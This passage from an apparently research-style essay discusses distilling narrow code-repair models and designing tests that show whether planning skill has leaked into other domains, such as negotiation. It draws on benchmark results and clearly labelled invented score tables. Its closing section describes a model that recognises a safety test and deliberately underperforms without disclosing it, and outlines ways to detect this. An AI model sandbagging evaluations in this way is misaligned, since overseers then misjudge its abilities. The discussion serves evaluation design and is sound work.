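The gradients of the two losses explain why. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.98 for the teacher and 0.001 for the student, and two wrong answers share the rest about equally in each model. Forward KL raises the student's score for the right answer (the number from which its probability is computed) with a gradient of 0.98 − 0.001, or about 0.98. Under reverse KL, the gradient is only about 0.01, because it is scaled by the student's own tiny probability. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore hardly learn an answer to which it gives almost no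 probability, but it can learn to reorder steps it can already take, because each of them already has a reasonable probability.

The contrast on real tasks was similar but smaller. After distillation from a teacher that had memorised facts from 2026, the student scored 9.6% on those facts, slightly below where it began. Distillation from a maths teacher raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. Tang and Yang tested new structures and new problems, but not new subjects, so their result doesn't show that planning learned on code would work on deals. It does show that distillation can transfer a model's method but not its facts, which is roughly what Drexler wanted and the reverse of what the company wants.

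### Why long reasoning may teach a general method

A student model can copy short answers by memorising which answers go with which questions, but it can't copy long reasoning this way. If a debugging session has 50 decisions with three sensible options at each, there are $3^{50}$ possible sessions, or about 700 billion trillion, so the student will almost never see the same one twice. To predict the teacher's next step, it has to work out the same things the teacher would, such as which explanation still fits the evidence and which test would rule out the most alternatives.

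On-policy training adds to this pressure, because the student also has to learn what to do after its own bad guesses. A small student has less capacity for a separate rule for every kind of bug, so one method that covers them all should be easier to store. A method such as "choose the test that rules out the most" isn't specific to code.

The student could still learn a version that works only on code. It might recognise promising tests from the appearance of the error message, much as AlphaZero recognises promising moves from the board position. Lin and colleagues trained models on planning problems in code, and these models often failed on the same problems in English, so a narrow version is possible, at least in small models. Both versions get the same loss if they predict the same steps, and the company has no way to specify the narrow one.

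The company could hide the teacher's reasoning and train the student only on finished patches. The student would then have much less of the method to copy, but it would probably also be worse at repairing code. Huan and colleagues' model learned much less maths from short solutions than from long exploratory ones.

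## Testing whether planning has stayed in its domain

Two code models could repair bugs equally well even if only one of them could plan a deal, so the company has to test its model outside code to find out which one it has built. No published attempt to build a narrow system appears to have included a full test of this kind. Michaud and colleagues tested their Python models only on Python, Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, and O'Brien and colleagues relied mainly on exam questions. Two other groups, Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, used planning benchmarks, but they were studying what training adds to a model, not trying to remove anything. Lin and colleagues came closest by posing the same planning problems in code and in English, though they weren't trying to confine the skill either.

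A test can pass a model that can still plan outside its domain (a false pass) or fail one that can't (a false failure). For a company worried about safety, a false pass is the worse mistake.

### Building the test

The company should choose planning tasks from at least two subjects outside code, including negotiation, which it tried to exclude, and one that nobody tried to exclude, such as organising a house move. A model that has learned to scramble its output whenever the word "contract" appears would fail at negotiation but could still plan the move, which would show that it can still plan outside code.

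Each task needs a briefing with every relevant fact, so that a failure caused by missing knowledge isn't mistaken for a lack of planning skill. Invented companies and products work best, because the starting model has no extra knowledge of them. Suppose a buyer wants free delivery and a lower price. In the briefing, the supplier pays for delivery only if the buyer has signed for two years, cuts the price only if the buyer has agreed to pay in advance, and makes no more concessions once it has cut the price. The buyer can get both by signing for two years, obtaining free delivery, agreeing to pay in advance, and then obtaining the lower price. A model that gets the lower price first loses the free delivery. More than one order works, so a short program should score answers by checking each plan against the rules.

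The same briefing can also provide matched questions that don't require planning. "Will the supplier pay for delivery after cutting the price?" requires only reading. "What does the buyer get by asking for the lower price first?" requires working out consequences, but not choosing steps. If a model answers both correctly and still can't find a good order for the requests, it lacks the ability to choose steps.

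Hanna and Ameisen found a small example of this in Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion weights. The models could work out that one dog remains when four out of five leave, but wrote "there are 1 dog" because they didn't choose the verb to suit the number that followed. *DeliveryGym* (2026) tested models on a larger pair of matched tasks in a simulated delivery job. They could carry out single orders reliably but had trouble planning a profitable shift.

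Two other models should take the same test. The first is the starting model, which shows what the narrowing removed. The second is a copy of the starting model that goes through the same narrowing without any training on code repair. If the code model plans deals better than this copy, planning has carried over from code repair to deals, and the difference between their scores shows how much of the remaining skill came from code.

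As a relearning test, the company should then retrain the model on a few hundred solved negotiations and repeat all the earlier tests on new tasks with different rules. As with the chess models, fast improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the skill. Such a model is hard to find for planning, because a model that reads and codes as well as the narrowed one has usually learned to plan too. An early checkpoint of the starting model, saved when it still planned badly, is a rough substitute. However, it is also worse at everything else, so it may learn slowly and make it seem that the narrowed model had kept a hidden planning skill even if it hadn't.

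Finally, the company should vary how many steps a plan needs. *HeroBench* (2025), a test set in a virtual game world, found that scores fall as plans get longer, as steps depend more on one another and as the numbers get tighter. The company should therefore change only the number of steps and pad the shorter briefings with irrelevant clauses to keep the reading equal. Some of the fall is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability

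$$P(n) = p^n$$

Suppose a system gets each step of a plan right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. At $p = 0.99$, it completes 98% of two-step plans and 85% of 16-step plans. At $p = 0.95$, it completes 90% and 44%. Slight general damage can therefore look like the loss of long-range planning, and results on short plans help to tell the two apart.

### ACPBench and its free-answer version

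Existing benchmarks can supply some of these tasks. ACPBench is suitable because its prompts describe the rules and the current situation, so the model needs no outside facts. Kokel and colleagues designed it to test the parts of planning separately, because an agent can reach a goal without planning. A 2026 version, ACPBench Hard, has 1,040 open-ended questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared the formats on open models of up to 27 billion weights. These are the average percentages of correct answers, calculated from the scores and gaps they report:

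| What the model must work out | Free answer | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan works | 45.5 | 49.2 | 71.3 |
| What an action changes | 46.0 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| What can ever become true | 29.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| What every plan must pass through | 24.5 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Which actions are possible now | 15.5 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| Which actions can ever become possible | 2.9 | 65.6 | 62.5 |

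Guessing explains part of the difference, but the rest is large enough to change what a company concludes about these models. If it tested them only with multiple choice, it would conclude that they are fairly good at finding possible actions, when they can mostly just recognise one in a short list.

A single average would also hide which part of planning a model had lost. Huang and colleagues found that two abilities explain the pattern of answers better than one. They call them operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it changes, and structural enumeration, which covers what the whole set of possible actions could eventually lead to. In their best model, the chance that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

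$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's strength at each ability, $b$ is how much of that ability the question requires, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength at one ability can't make up for weakness at the other. A system with a 90% chance on operational reasoning and a 10% chance on structural enumeration succeeds 9% of the time.

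Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration. Tracing what a line of code does seems to exercise operational reasoning, so I expect most carry-over from debugging to appear there, and the company should report those scores separately. It should also drop any question type on which the starting model already scores near zero, because a loss of skill would not show up in scores that low.

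### Boxes on a grid

*Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version of BoxNet, in which a robot arm sits in each square of a grid. Each arm can pass a box to a neighbouring square, put a box on a target in its own square, or do nothing. The arms must get every box to its target in as few steps as possible. In a harder version, boxes can collide. Testers can also adjust the difficulty by changing the number of arms, which ranges from 4 to 32.

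In the original version, models chose one round of moves at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Cheng and colleagues used a version in which the model must write the complete plan. It comes from a library of generated puzzles described in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable, because feedback lets a model correct a bad plan as it goes.

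BoxNet represents squares as pairs of coordinates and requires answers as structured data of the kind programmers write every day. A code model's success on it might therefore show only that the model plans well in something close to code. The company could rewrite the same puzzles as emails from a warehouse manager and compare the scores. Lin and colleagues' small models often failed when a problem moved from code to English, so the scores could differ considerably.

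Low scores are also a problem because they leave little room for a decline. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, solved 3.8% of BoxNet tasks per attempt. More attempts help, but even 1,024 failures in a row don't prove that the ability is absent. If the true chance of success is $q$, the chance of that many failures is $(1-q)^{1024}$, which is above 5% whenever $q$ is below 0.29%. A company that runs its model a million times could still see nearly 3,000 successes.

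### Plans that last many stages

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests longer work by having agents investigate artificial worlds with hidden laws. The agents take readings over a series of stages and keep notes in a notebook of limited size. A strong model solved 8 of 14 eight-stage campaigns, while the benchmark's reference solver solved 13. Longer campaigns, of up to 20 stages, still caused OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to fail, but adding more hidden structure did not.

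*Openhagen Worlds* attributes the long failures to memory and planning, not to badly formatted answers. All 32 used up the whole budget, and in 29 the model wrote fewer notes than the notebook could hold. The test is realistic but hard to interpret, because a user can fix poor memory with a larger notebook or a reminder to take notes. A company therefore shouldn't treat this kind of failure as evidence that the model can't plan.

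*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) is a useful complement because it scores plans without running them, both in segments of one to three steps and as complete plans. Its tasks include broken tools, irrelevant tools and goals that no plan can reach. However, the grader is a language model, which may give a high score to a plan that only sounds sensible.

### An invented example

Suppose the company narrows a general model in three ways, producing Models A, B and C. It tests each model on 1,000 tasks of each kind. The factual questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Every planning task comes with a full briefing. All the numbers in this table are invented.

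| Test (% correct) | Starting model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 62 | 64 | 60 | 31 |
| Business facts, no briefing | 78 | 29 | 28 | 27 |
| Reading questions about a briefing | 94 | 92 | 91 | 48 |
| Two-step plans for deals | 85 | 84 | 35 | 30 |
| Eight-step plans for deals | 46 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| Eight-step plans after retraining | 50 | 51 | 7 | 5 |

Model A has lost its knowledge of business but can still plan. It would have passed as narrow on a test of business facts. However, when a user pastes in a briefing, it plans as well as the original model.

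The copy without code training shows where Model A's skill came from. Suppose that copy solves 39% of the eight-step plans, eight points fewer than Model A. The standard error of the difference between two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The error is 2.2 points for 1,000 tasks, so the eight-point difference is very unlikely to be luck. With only 100 tasks, the error would be 7 points, and the company couldn't rule out luck. Most of Model A's planning came from its general training, and debugging added to it.

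Model B has lost both, which is what the company wants. It still repairs code and understands the briefings, so its failure to plan deals is specific. Retraining raises its score on the long plans from 4% to 7%. If an early checkpoint that also began at 4% reaches 8% after the same retraining, Model B shows no sign of a hidden skill. If Model B had jumped to 40%, the company should conclude that the narrowing had only suppressed planning. No one has yet published a model with Model B's pattern of scores.

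Model C's planning scores are even lower than Model B's, which looks like a better result, but they are lower only because Model C got worse at everything. It can't answer half of the simple questions about the briefing, so it has little chance of combining eight conditions into a plan. To test whether it can still plan, the company could look only at briefings whose reading questions it answered correctly. If it plans as well as the starting model on those, the narrowing damaged its reading but not its planning. Nobody would buy Model C in any case, because it has also lost half of its ability to repair code.

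### How a capable planner passes as narrow

An unfamiliar answer format is the simplest cause of a false pass, and it probably explains why Qwen3-14B-Base once scored below chance on ACPBench. A company can catch this by counting how many answers its scoring program could read. It can also count refusals separately from bad plans, since a reply like "I only help with software" doesn't show whether the model can plan.

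Strict scoring produces the same error. *PlanningBench* (2026) scores each model on the share of plans that meet every requirement and on the average share of requirements met. Qwen3-14B scored 0% on the first measure and 25.7% on the second. A model could score zero on the strict measure both before and after narrowing, whether it had lost half of its ability or none.

Weak prompting can also hide an ability. On ACPBench's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 66.7% with a bare question and 82.0% with two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. No prompt is best for every model. When Huang and colleagues asked for reasoning about what is reachable, most Qwen models improved on those questions and all three Gemma 4 models got worse. The company should therefore try several prompts on each model and keep its best score, since a prompt that suited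 the starting model may not suit the narrowed one.

Someone with access to the weights can look for ability that a model's answers don't show. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. For questions about what an action changes, the probes reached 88%. If a narrowed model's answers get much worse while its probe scores stay high, it has probably kept part of the skill. High probe scores justify more tests but don't prove this, because the probe might be picking up clues that the model never uses.

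Tools can restore abilities that a system's network lacks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) wraps a language model in a set of agents that restate a problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning, so that a conventional planning program can solve it. This raised GPT-5-mini's score on PlanBench, an older test, from 76.6% to 91.6%.

Whether such tools help depends on how well the model writes code. On ACPBench Hard's questions about what can become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% by reasoning in words but only 35.4% when it had to write a Python program that listed the possibilities, mostly because it mistranslated the problem. Whenever its program listed them correctly, it got the answer right. A model built to repair code might make far fewer of those mistakes, so the company should repeat its tests with a Python interpreter, a notebook and a document search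 to measure what a customer can do with the product. The scores without tools measure only what is in the network.

### How a narrow model fails the test

False failures mostly happen when someone or something else has done the planning. Multiple-choice options can contain the plan. *APTBench* (2025) uses them because a base model that can't yet follow instructions can still pick the best plan from a list. However, picking a plan takes less skill than making one. A briefing can also give the plan away by listing the conditions in the order the buyer should meet them, so the company should shuffle the conditions.

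A single success in 1,024 attempts matters if a program can find it automatically, as in BoxNet. In a real negotiation, a person would have to recognise the one good plan among a thousand bad ones, and anyone able to do that would have little need for the model.

It is harder to rule out that a model has already practised on the test. *REASONING GYM* generates unlimited new puzzles, which stops a model from memorising the answers but not from practising that type of puzzle, and it is designed for training as well as testing. A model that has trained on sliding-block puzzles may solve a 50-move example without being able to plan anything else. The company should keep its own tasks private and write new ones for each round of tests.

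### Models that recognise the test or hold back

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. A model that recognised a test might plan worse than in ordinary use, without disclosing it. Suppose, as another invented case, that a narrowed model can still solve 46% of the eight-step plans but solves only 28% when it recognises a test. The company would wrongly credit its narrowing with the 18-point difference, which is more than a third of the ability the model still has.

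The company can check whether the model is holding back by giving it the same negotiation twice, once as part of a safety evaluation and once as an ordinary customer's request. A large difference in the results would suggest that it is. A small difference wouldn't rule it out, because the model may recognise both as tests. A small code model may be worse at spotting tests than a leading general model, but a company that distils its model from a leading one can't assume this.

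Invented company names and tidy lists of rules are obvious signs of a test. The company could make its briefings look more like real work by adding irrelevant emails, spelling mistakes and a few contradictions, but each of these also makes the briefings harder to read and the plans harder to check. The relearning test also gives some protection, because training on correct plans directly discourages a model from holding back. A model that could plan all along should therefore improve much faster than the early checkpoint.
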